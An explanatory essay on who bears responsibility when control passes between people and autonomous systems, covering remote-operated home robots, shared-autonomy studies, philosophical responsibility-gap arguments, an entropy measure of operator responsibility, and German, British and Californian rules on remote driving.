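If water gets into his lungs and he develops pneumonia, people will ask why the daughter, two steps away, did nothing. She probably could have pushed the arm aside, since 1X lists NEO's joints as 95 percent backdrivable, meaning they move easily when pushed. But if nobody had told her she was allowed to push a robot while a professional was operating it, it would be unfair to blame her much. To satisfy the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, the company only had to tell her before the first session that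 she could push the arm away at any time. She would then bear more of the responsibility, which some relatives may not want.

### How much help people want

A man who held the controls himself could avoid some of this. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm to objects with a joystick while software blended in its own commands. The software's share of control, α, affected only the direction of movement. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so even at α = 1 they could stop it by letting go. This separates the power to steer from the power to stop, which other systems combine. When a robot holds a cup to someone's mouth, the power to stop matters more. Letting go can still fail as a safeguard, since a person who coughs may clench the joystick instead of releasing it.

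As the policy's share of control rose, participants felt less in control but moved the arm along shorter paths. Longer paths correlated moderately with higher control scores (0.52). In some trials where the policy's share was high, the path was nearly ideal and the control score was still above neutral, so performance and felt control don't always conflict.

Collier and colleagues then gave participants a dial to set α themselves. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of 192 trials, but the dial started there, and in two thirds of trials nobody changed it partway through. Settings away from that default are more informative. About 20 percent of all trials averaged close to full autonomy and under 5 percent used no autonomy, even though participants felt less in control with full autonomy.

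Those participants were mostly in their twenties or younger, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results to disabled users. Older studies they summarise suggest that disabled users may have different preferences. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Participants in a study of robot-assisted feeding also tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control. One possible explanation is that a student in a laboratory sees the arm as a way to pick up a golf ball, while someone who depends on it every day sees operating it as one of the few things they can still do for themselves.

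*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) cites evidence that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot when it makes more mistakes. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of preferences across household tasks, notes that its small sample may not represent the public. It calls for research with physically disabled people, whose willingness to use a care robot depends significantly on how much control they feel they have.

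Automated help need not reduce an operator's sense of control if it comes in short, clearly marked episodes. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Shared Autonomy* with 30 people who each operated two pairs of robot arms. Software estimated their mood from their face, heart signals and movements. After one second of apparent stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness, it could take over one arm while the person kept control of the other. Participants spent up to 39.7 percent more time in what Liang and colleagues call productive states than they did under manual control, with comparable performance and sense of control. During an episode, the operator's control arm moves along with the robot's, so the operator can feel that the software has taken over. Sarter and Woods recommended touch as one of the signals for countering mode confusion.

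The same design could go badly wrong at the kitchen table. The man's coughing would alarm the operator, and after a second the software might take control of the arm from her and continue the planned movement. An explicit stop would end the episode, but her calming down would not. Liang and colleagues describe their system as a conservative prototype and did not design it for feeding people. Still, a system that responds to the operator's distress also needs some way to respond to the patient's.

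These findings provide little evidence about safety. Collier and colleagues measured path length, and Liang and colleagues measured mood, workload and task performance. Data on near misses with people within the robot's reach would be more useful to a family deciding whether to let a robot near someone's mouth.

### Who has agreed to be watched

The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X has promised to operate the robot remotely only with the homeowner's approval, and to let owners choose the times and tasks in an app. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that the company will blur people who don't want to appear on video and let owners define no-go zones. These measures are sensible, but the evidence for most of them is still the company's word. Børnich also acknowledged that security breaches remain possible.

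These privacy controls also suit housework better than care. Blurring the man's face would protect his privacy but also hide his cough. Making the bathroom a no-go zone would keep an operator out of a room where an older person may well fall. It is also unclear what a no-go zone means. Ynetnews reported that the robot can't enter one under remote control, while The Robot Report described zones where it "will never go". If the restriction applies only to remote control, the robot could still bring its cameras in while operating autonomously.

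The published documents don't settle such questions. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, including payments, cookies and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or remote operators. In its pre-order terms, the company asks buyers to consent to that policy, defines "you" as the person placing the order, and leaves the terms of sale until purchase. Those later terms may be much more specific. But a daughter who clicks "agree" consents only for herself, not for her father, a visiting nurse or a grandchild.

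TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that 1X promised in its FAQ not to sell customers' data or build profiles from it, and to let customers opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out early matters because, as privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar, it is virtually impossible to undo a model's training on someone's data. TechRadar also polled its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 409 had doubts but liked the thought of a housekeeping robot, 340 chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy", and 48 were happy with the idea. The public may be warier, since followers of a gadget site are probably keener on robots than most people.

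When permission for remote control is given in an app days in advance, people in the home can't tell from it when a person is watching through the robot's cameras. 1X lists lighted rings on NEO's ears that show its "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", but this description doesn't specify whether they signal remote control. A distinct light would help a cleaner or a guest who knew what it meant. The spoken announcement in the Wall Street Journal's test was better because it needed no explanation.

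Dementia weakens both kinds of notice. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person can make a decision even if they can retain the relevant information only for a short time. The man could therefore validly agree at two o'clock to take a drink from a robot that a stranger operates, and by ten past two not know that anyone is there. He would then need to hear the facts again. An operator could give her name before every contact, explain that she is moving the arm, and treat it as a refusal if he turns his head away. If he can't understand even that explanation, someone else has to decide in his interests, and buying the robot doesn't by itself give the daughter the authority to do so.

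A voice from the robot may also confuse the user about what he is talking to. *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026) cites experts who warned that lifelike robots could make people, particularly children and older people, more vulnerable to misinformation, loss of privacy and emotional attachment. If the remote operators work shifts, a user who grows fond of the robot may be confiding in a different stranger each day.

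### Incidents and the safety standard

Hardly any accidents with remotely operated home or care robots are on the public record, and the press accounts of NEO and Tau describe none. This is weak evidence of safety because few of these robots are in use, they work out of public view, and no rule like the federal order on robotaxi crashes requires their operators to publicly report what goes wrong.

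ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, would not bring incidents to light either, because it contains no duty to report accidents. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people or transport them, and it excludes medical devices. Manufacturers following it must identify hazards before sale, reduce the risks through design and protective measures, and inform users about any remaining risks. They could do all this and never tell anyone about a choking incident. A good hazard analysis should at least consider a cup that stops while tilted. The safety figures 1X advertises, such as a low head-injury score and joints that can't pinch, concern collisions and trapped fingers.

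American law requires a company to promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but an operator's pouring too fast is not clearly a product defect, and the agency generally keeps such reports confidential. For medical devices, manufacturers and nursing homes have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This rule would cover a feeding arm sold as a medical device, but might not cover a household humanoid doing the same job. Even when the rule applies, someone has to connect the injury to the device. If the man's pneumonia appeared three days after the drink, his doctor would have little reason to ask about a robot, and the company might be the only party with a recording of the cough.

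## Whether responsibility gaps exist and how they could be closed

If the company released its recording of the drink, viewers could see when the policy took over the arm and how long the operator took to stop it. They might still disagree about whether anybody was to blame for the man's pneumonia. Some philosophers think machines that learn will cause more and more harms for which nobody is to blame. Others think somebody is nearly always to blame, though often not the person nearest the controls.

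### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. In outline, he argues as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns as it works can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. If the machine then causes harm because of something it has learned, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.
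4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concludes that the gap will keep widening until people change their moral practice and their laws.

Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the operator and the maker. The manual specifies what the machine will do, which gives the operator control, while the maker remains responsible for defects. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. This division breaks down when a machine can learn. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would.

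The second premise is the weakest because it treats two kinds of prediction as one. The maker could not have known that the robot would hit this child on this afternoon, but could easily have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might run into somebody, and could have limited its speed. Matthias replies to a similar point about lifts that learn. He writes that knowing 97 percent of them work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That seems wrong, because people blame a drunk driver for hitting someone even though he didn't know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone.

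Another of Matthias's examples is closer to a handoff. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Poor visibility and delay were enough to take away the technician's control, even though the vehicle had learned nothing. Remote operation could therefore leave nobody to blame even if the policy never changed, although whoever decided to drive in a sandstorm might still be responsible.

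### A weapon that picks its own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and the more it learns for itself, the less they control it. The commanding officer would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, as she would be for a stray artillery shell. But if it really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish her for the choice. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer.

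He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them, and whose commanders do not control them. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

Sparrow's conclusion doesn't apply to robotaxis, because few people would call road transport unjust just because nobody is to blame for some deaths. Sparrow considers only three candidates for responsibility and leaves out whoever bought the weapon or judged it ready for use.

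His remarks about human oversight are more useful here. He writes that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that a version of it returns when she relies on information from an AI system. For example, a fighter pilot may fire because an icon on her display marks another aircraft as hostile. On East Oltorf Street the roles were reversed, since the software made the final decision and relied on a person's answer. In both cases the information and the decision came from different sources, which makes it easy for everyone involved to place the blame elsewhere.

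### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this debate has concentrated on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility that can also be absent. The table applies their four gaps to cases from earlier sections.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | At the kerb, the operator had control without knowledge and the developer had knowledge without control |
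| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | An agent can explain why she answered "no" but not why the car then moved |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Officials who allow robotaxis cannot say how often remote staff intervene |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and who are able and motivated to do it | Each of two hospitals assumes that the other has checked the backup surgeon |

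None of these gaps requires a machine that learns. Large organisations already produced them, because when many people each contribute a little to a decision, it can be hard to find one who is answerable for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A handoff involves at least one more person in the decision, and often another employer.

A handoff can open all four gaps, but some are easier to close than others. The culpability gap at the kerb closes once we include the manager who had read about the near misses among those to blame. Better records would do much to close both accountability gaps. The active gap matters most, because it exists before anyone is hurt and helps to cause the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into failing to recognise an obligation and being unable or unmotivated to meet it. The two hospitals have the first problem. An operator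 with twenty robots on her list has the second, so telling her again to be careful won't help.

### Blame for taking the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the claim that a commander has no control over what an autonomous weapon does. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not.

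Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous drone, which mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. She did not control that bombing, because in many similar situations the drone would have made no mistake. But she did control whether anyone faced the risk of a mistaken bombing, since the risk existed if she sent the drone and not otherwise. Himmelreich argues that this control partly grounds her responsibility, as long as she had a real choice about deploying the drone.

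The same reasoning applies to an executive who puts 3,000 robotaxis on the road. She controls whether children face any risk of a robotaxi passing their school bus, even though she doesn't control whether a particular car does so. This answers Matthias and Sparrow's argument about control. It helps less with knowledge, the other condition for blame, which Himmelreich sets aside. He also allows that being responsible may mean owing people an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame. An executive who could not have known about a flaw still owes an explanation. If she keeps the cars running after several reports of the flaw, she probably deserves blame too.

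Control over a risk isn't enough for blame, however, because the head of any car company knows that some of its cars will kill people. The risk also has to be unreasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is culpable. We already tolerate the occasional collapse of a bridge when everyone took proper care. They think we can tolerate such harms from AI too if its makers keep the risk as low as technically feasible, both in total and for each person exposed.

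Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that nobody yet knows what proper care consists of for these systems, so the comparison with bridges relies on a standard that hasn't been established. They also worry that engineers would end up setting that standard for themselves. Courts used to judge medical negligence largely by what other doctors considered acceptable, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be self-serving. The objection is a good one for remote assistance, because outsiders who don't know how often staff intervene can't tell whether a given error rate reflects proper care.

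Other critics also look for the responsible person higher up. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who answers for a weapon. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Schulzke's solution works better for an army than for a delivery robot, whose manufacturer, software developer and operating company may be separate firms. Such firms cannot give each other orders, so no chain of command can settle who is responsible when their contracts do not.

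### One wrong answer

Suppose a remote operator finishes one request and receives another from a car, to check whether the bus ahead has its warning signals on. She looks for four seconds and wrongly answers "no". The car then drives past children boarding the bus, much as one did on East Oltorf Street. Other people wrote the question, set her response-time targets and decided what the car would do with her answer.

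On Himmelreich's definition, she may well have controlled the outcome. He uses "order" loosely enough to include an answer, and if "no" reliably sends the car past while "yes" makes it wait, the outcome depends on her answer. Lack of control is therefore a poor excuse for her, even though she had no formal authority over the car. A better excuse is that she did not realise the signals were on, and may not have realised that the car would act on her answer alone.

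Whether that ignorance excuses her depends on how avoidable it was. The company could test this by showing the same video and question to 100 other trained operators and giving each four seconds to answer. If 98 answered correctly, she was probably careless and deserves some blame. If 40 made the same mistake, the main cause was the question, the picture or the time limit, so the blame belongs mainly to the people who approved them.

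The people who deployed the system can't plead ignorance as easily as she can. The mistake surprises her, but a company whose staff answer 100,000 questions a day with 99.9 percent accuracy can expect 100 wrong answers a day. Nobody can predict which answers will be wrong, but the company can plan for them. Tracing the blame back to those who deployed the system therefore works well in this case.

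Adding up individual blame works less well if every fault was small. The question might have been slightly ambiguous, the training a little short on school buses, and the speed target a few seconds too tight. If each person behind these decisions did about as well as a competent colleague would have, their combined blame is much less than the harm seems to call for. This is the best argument that a culpability gap exists. The company would still owe the children's parents an explanation and have to fix the problem, and calling the harm a responsibility gap should not excuse it from either.

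### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was closest when something went wrong. M. C. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology and its designers.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car in automated mode hit her after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator, who was sitting in the car and could have intervened. The operator may have been negligent, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it too simple to treat her negligence as the whole explanation. In their view, some of the moral blame also appears to belong to Uber, which chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, and to Arizona's authorities,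 who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

A gap and a crumple zone can occur together. When nobody seems to be at fault, victims and the public still want someone to blame, and the person at the controls is the easiest to find. People higher up may meanwhile feel less responsible than they are. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that AI can work as "a kind of moral car wash" for leaders. Confidence scores and procedures separate them from the decision to kill, so they experience the violence as technically authorised rather than as their own. A manager who sees only a dashboard of average handling times could feel similarly detached from the harm a car did to a child.

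### What people feel responsible for

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choices available to an operator affect her sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A sound announced each handover, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. An AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all.

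Participants with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to causing it. Having more than two options made no significant difference, so a second option was enough to make people feel more responsible.

In the experiment's last emergency, every available action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants with six options were no more able to save the drone than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. This is troubling because a company could exploit it by giving its operators a second button that does nothing, and they might then accept blame for failures they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

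They also found that only the participants with a single option made better decisions than the rest, and this was also the point at which people stopped feeling responsible. If an AI can reliably narrow the choice to one option, it is hard to see what the person adds. But the simulated AI never removed the right answer in the first nine emergencies, and real systems sometimes will.

The participants were novices rating themselves after a simulation with no real victims, so the study can't show how a jury or a newspaper would divide the blame. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not depend on how many options they had. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, according to the abstract, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. Across all groups, people held the AI and its developer equally responsible.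 That is worrying if operators think the same way, because an operator who believes the software can be responsible has less reason to check it.

### Measuring the operator's share

Since feelings are a poor guide to how much an operator contributed, a measure based on behaviour would be useful. Douer and Meyer propose one that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Where a machine makes a suggestion and a person decides, her share of causal responsibility is

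Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome of the whole system, Y is the machine's suggestion and H is entropy. The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before the suggestion is known, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Her share is 0 if the suggestion always determines the outcome, and 1 if it gives no information about the outcome.

Suppose a robot suggests "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and the operator departs from each suggestion in 5 percent of cases. The outcomes are then evenly split too, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know that the robot suggested "go", there is a 95 percent chance that it goes and a 5 percent chance that it waits. The remaining uncertainty is

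−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The calculation for "wait" is the same, so her share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29. It is larger than 5 percent because even rare departures make the outcome noticeably harder to predict.

| How often she departs from the suggestion | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 |
| 5 percent | 0.29 |
| 20 percent | 0.72 |
| 50 percent | 1 |
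| 95 percent | 0.29 |
| Always | 0 |

The lower rows show that this score is far from a measure of blame. An operator who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets the maximum score. One who always does the opposite of what the robot suggests gets 0, because the suggestion still predicts the outcome perfectly. A high score means that the operator made the outcome hard to predict from the robot's suggestion, but she may have had no good reason for her decisions, or no reason at all.

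Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for a perfectly rational operator who helps a weapon distinguish targets from harmless objects. Her share falls as the machine improves. In their example, it is below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two apart, and close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as good. It rises again if she and the designers disagree sharply about how bad each kind of mistake is, because she then has reason to distrust even a very accurate machine. They warn that as machines improve, companies may keep people in the loop only to satisfy regulators. The score could help expose this before an accident, which is probably its best use.

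This measure is much less helpful for judging a single accident. The operator's 0.29 is an average over many decisions, including those where nothing went wrong. If the robot hit someone, her score would be the same whether she had agreed within a second to its suggestion to "go" or overruled a correct suggestion to wait, though most people would blame her more for overruling it. The developer's share of the blame depends on what the developer knew and could have changed, so it is not simply the remaining 0.71.

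Remote advice causes a further difficulty because the person speaks first and the machine then decides. Suppose a car asks for help only when it has no idea what to do, and then always follows the operator's answer. If we count only what the car knew before asking, that knowledge does not help predict the outcome, so the operator's share is 1. But the general version of the formula treats the car's choice of action as part of the automation. That choice already includes the operator's answer and fully determines the outcome, so the operator's share is 0. Anyone who quotes such a figure after a crash should have to explain which calculation produced it.

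### Explanations, payments and volunteers

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that making the software easier to explain is neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce responsibility gaps. Engineers may be able to work out months later how the software reached a decision that nobody could have predicted at the time. And a manager who does not understand the software at all can be to blame for putting a vehicle on the road, because she knew that nobody could predict what it would do. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but it is closer to a reason to blame someone who knew about it and had a choice.

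Making companies pay regardless of fault would help victims cover costs such as hospital bills, but it would not show who should have acted differently. It would also have no effect on risky conduct that hurts no one, and a rich company may prefer to pay rather than change its software.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. A robotaxi company's chief executive could already do this. Volunteering would not make her culpable for an unforeseeable crash, just as offering to take a child's punishment for theft does not make a parent guilty of it. But she would have to explain the crash in public, and she would have a strong personal reason to ask beforehand what happens when an agent gives a wrong answer. Accepting responsibility in advance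 would therefore do more to close gaps in accountability and active responsibility than gaps in culpability.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to address responsibility gaps by designing for meaningful human control, an idea that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Their version has two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the whole system, people included, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
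- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what it can and cannot do. The same person is aware that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires someone to hold the controls. A driverless car in its own lane, with readable signs and few surprises, could satisfy both without supervision. An operator with a joystick may still fail to provide meaningful control if she doesn't understand the machine or if it does not respond to what she has good reason to want. Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability supports the tracing condition, since there would be no point in tracing an action to someone who could not have done better.

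Waymo's pool of remote agents is a hard case because an agent may judge whether a car's seats are clean and, a minute later, whether a bus is loading children. Suppose she notices a child running towards the bus from behind a van. If she can only answer "yes" or "no" to whether the bus's signals are on, she cannot pass on this excellent reason for the car to wait. The car might detect the child itself, in which case the system as a whole still tracks the reason, but she would have contributed nothing to that. A button that means "wait, something is wrong" would improve tracking with little extra effort.

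Tracing is harder for a pool to satisfy. Training can teach an agent what the cars do in general, but her knowledge goes out of date whenever an update changes how much her answers influence them. She sees a few seconds of each journey and may never learn what happened next, so she has little chance to discover her mistakes. If two agents handle successive requests from one car, each may know half of what matters. Tracing requires one person with enough knowledge and ability, so the company can't satisfy it by combining what the two agents know.

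A company might try to meet the requirement for "sufficient" knowledge on paper, by having every agent complete a course and sign a statement that she understands the system. This is easier to get away with because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't define "sufficient". The signature would not give her more time or a better view. It would mainly make her easier to blame, so a requirement meant to prevent moral crumple zones would help create one.

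The tracing condition can instead pick out the person who approves a question's wording and decides how far the car should rely on the answer, who is a better candidate than the agent. That person can study error rates across the whole pool of agents, test the question on agents before any car sends it, and withdraw it if too many get it wrong. At some companies, one team may write the questions while another decides what the car does with the answers, and nobody may understand both. Management could solve that by giving one person both jobs, along with the authority to take cars off the road.

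## How law and records settle who was in control

After a crash, police and courts usually start with the driver rather than the person who designed the handoff, because traffic law places most of its duties on whoever is driving. While control passes between a person and a policy, there may be one driver, two possible drivers or none. Germany, Britain and California all have relevant rules, which can lead to different conclusions about the same handoff.

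### Germany's two remote roles

Since 1 December 2025, German law has treated a person who steers a road vehicle from a control room as its driver. The rule comes from the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), a trial ordinance that expires at the end of November 2030. The person counts as the driver while they are steering or obliged to steer, so letting go of the controls during a handoff does not by itself end their responsibility.

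The ordinance lets the remote driver drive only one vehicle at a time. She must be in Germany, be at least 21, have held a licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. Before taking over, she signs in with a personal key and confirms that she is ready. Equipment at her desk checks that she is present and attentive, and if she leaves or ignores a warning, the vehicle must enter its fallback state on its own. The vehicle must also have automatic emergency braking, which Tesla's letter to Senator Markey did not mention.

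The law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* notes that the one-vehicle limit applies to driving, not to monitoring. It gives the example of a future delivery van that needs help getting round roadworks. An operator drives the van past them for a few seconds, then returns control to the automated system. She may also monitor other vans.

The rules on latency are unusually exact. The delay in the video plus the delay in her commands may total 0.2 seconds. If the total, L, is longer, her station has to warn her and display a lower speed, at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it did before:

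new speed = current speed × 0.2 / L

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h. If the delay is the same after she slows down, the station recalculates from 40 km/h and gets 32 km/h. A connection that stays slightly too slow will eventually bring the vehicle almost to a halt.

The German Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Gesetze im Internet, 2003), creates a different remote role for autonomous vehicles, the technical supervisor. She does not drive and need not watch constantly. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops and sends her a proposed manoeuvre and data. She must approve the manoeuvre if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. She can also switch off autonomous driving at any time, which puts the vehicle into its fallback state.

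The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. A road vehicle built like the robot at the kerb would fail this requirement, because an operator's mark could override its sensors. The supervisor also decides on the manoeuvre, whereas the agent on East Oltorf Street only answered a question about a bus. That makes it harder for her to assume somebody else is judging whether the vehicle should move.

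Drivers and technical supervisors face different legal risks. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, a driver is presumed to be at fault and has to prove that she took proper care. A technical supervisor is liable under general tort law, without that presumption, if she negligently breaches her duties. An employee who supervises a van therefore takes on the burden of proof when she takes over the steering. Her screen should show which role she is in, since she cannot otherwise see the legal difference.

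Under German law, the keeper is liable in either case, regardless of fault. The only exception is force majeure, which doesn't normally include a fault in the vehicle's automation. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they shouldn't have to wait for anyone to establish who was steering. This has largely closed the gap in compensation, although an injured person may still want to know who should have acted differently.

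Calling the remote operator a driver also gives her duties she can't perform. Bird & Bird asks in *Germany* how she is supposed to put out a warning triangle, secure a load or wait at the scene of an accident. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, those duties should belong to somebody who can reach the vehicle. The firm also expects further debate about liability when the technology fails. Most of the organisational duties fall on the keeper, which may be a haulage company, although many who commented on the draft wanted to assign them to the company operating the remote-control technology.

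### Britain's transition period

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a deadline for the handoff from a self-driving feature to a person in the vehicle. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. When the feature needs her to take over, it issues a transition demand, which starts a transition period. Until that period ends, she is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, with some exceptions. Afterwards she has a driver's responsibilities, whether or not she has touched the wheel.

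To be authorised, the vehicle must also make the demand noticeable, allow enough time for a person to take over, keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. The last requirement matters because a user who has fallen asleep may legally become the driver without waking up.

Journeys with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems. A second company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can penalise either company without first identifying an individual driver. The Act's immunity would not protect an employee who steers from a control room, because she is not in the vehicle. In separate advice on remote driving in 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended against prosecuting remote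 drivers for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer already has to pay the victims when a legally recognised automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

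### California and the federal government

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that let police issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the manufacturer when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation. Nobody has to decide first whether a policy, a prompt or an agent caused the violation. The DMV can then limit the company's fleet size, speed or operating area. Some provisions took effect when the state approved the rules on 28 April 2026, and others follow in stages.

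Manufacturers must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, dispatchers spent far longer than that on hold with Waymo. Once an emergency official marks an area as closed, a company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. These rules concern the remote staff's most basic task, being reachable, and a city can check compliance by timing the company's responses.

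The regulations also set licence, permit and training standards for remote staff. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed its definitions of remote driver and remote assistant to match J3016 after companies objected to earlier versions. The distinction between driving and advising therefore has legal consequences in California, including in borderline cases such as Waymo's 2 mph recovery tool.

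The same document explains why California stopped collecting disengagement reports, in which companies had to count each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if a failure kept the system from doing its part of the driving reliably. The department argues that the old counts gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. That is a fair objection to using the counts to judge safety, but they were also one of the few public records of how often control changed hands, and a precautionary takeover can go wrong too. New reports on immobilised driverless vehicles will replace some of that information, because the definition of "immobilised" includes vehicles that needed a remote driver.

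No federal statute settles who is driving during a remote handoff. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver when interpreting certain vehicle safety standards, but that interpretation doesn't determine who is liable for a crash. States license drivers and write most traffic law. Senator Markey has promised a bill with national rules for remote operators, but Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. Such a law would be most useful if it made companies publish the intervention rates they withheld from Markey.

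### A crash ten seconds after the request

Suppose a delivery van is driving itself at 50 km/h when its policy signals for a human to take over because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The van continues at that speed, and ten seconds and 139 metres later it hits a parked lorry and injures the man inside. In one version, a woman in the driver's seat does nothing. In the other, the seat is empty and a remote operator accepts control eight seconds after the signal.

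| Place | Person in the seat does nothing | Remote operator accepts at second 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | She is the driver throughout and has to show that her delay was excusable | She is the driver from second 8, and possibly from second 0 |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | She is immune until the transition period ends, then has a driver's responsibilities | The Act gives her no immunity, and the licensed operator answers for its oversight |
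| California | If she is a test driver, she should have been ready to take over immediately | The manufacturer can receive a notice for a violation by the van; who answers for the last two seconds is less clear |

In the German version with a person in the seat, the Road Traffic Act lets her look away from the road but requires her to take over without delay when the system signals her to. According to a Deutscher Bundestag document, this means without culpable hesitation, which courts judge case by case. Ten seconds may be too short, since drivers in the slowest of the takeover studies described earlier took almost twice that on average. If the request was a small icon with no sound, she might well be able to prove that she took proper care. Such cases should be rare for now, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW both announced in early 2026 that they would drop the German systems this rule covers,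 citing high costs and weak demand.

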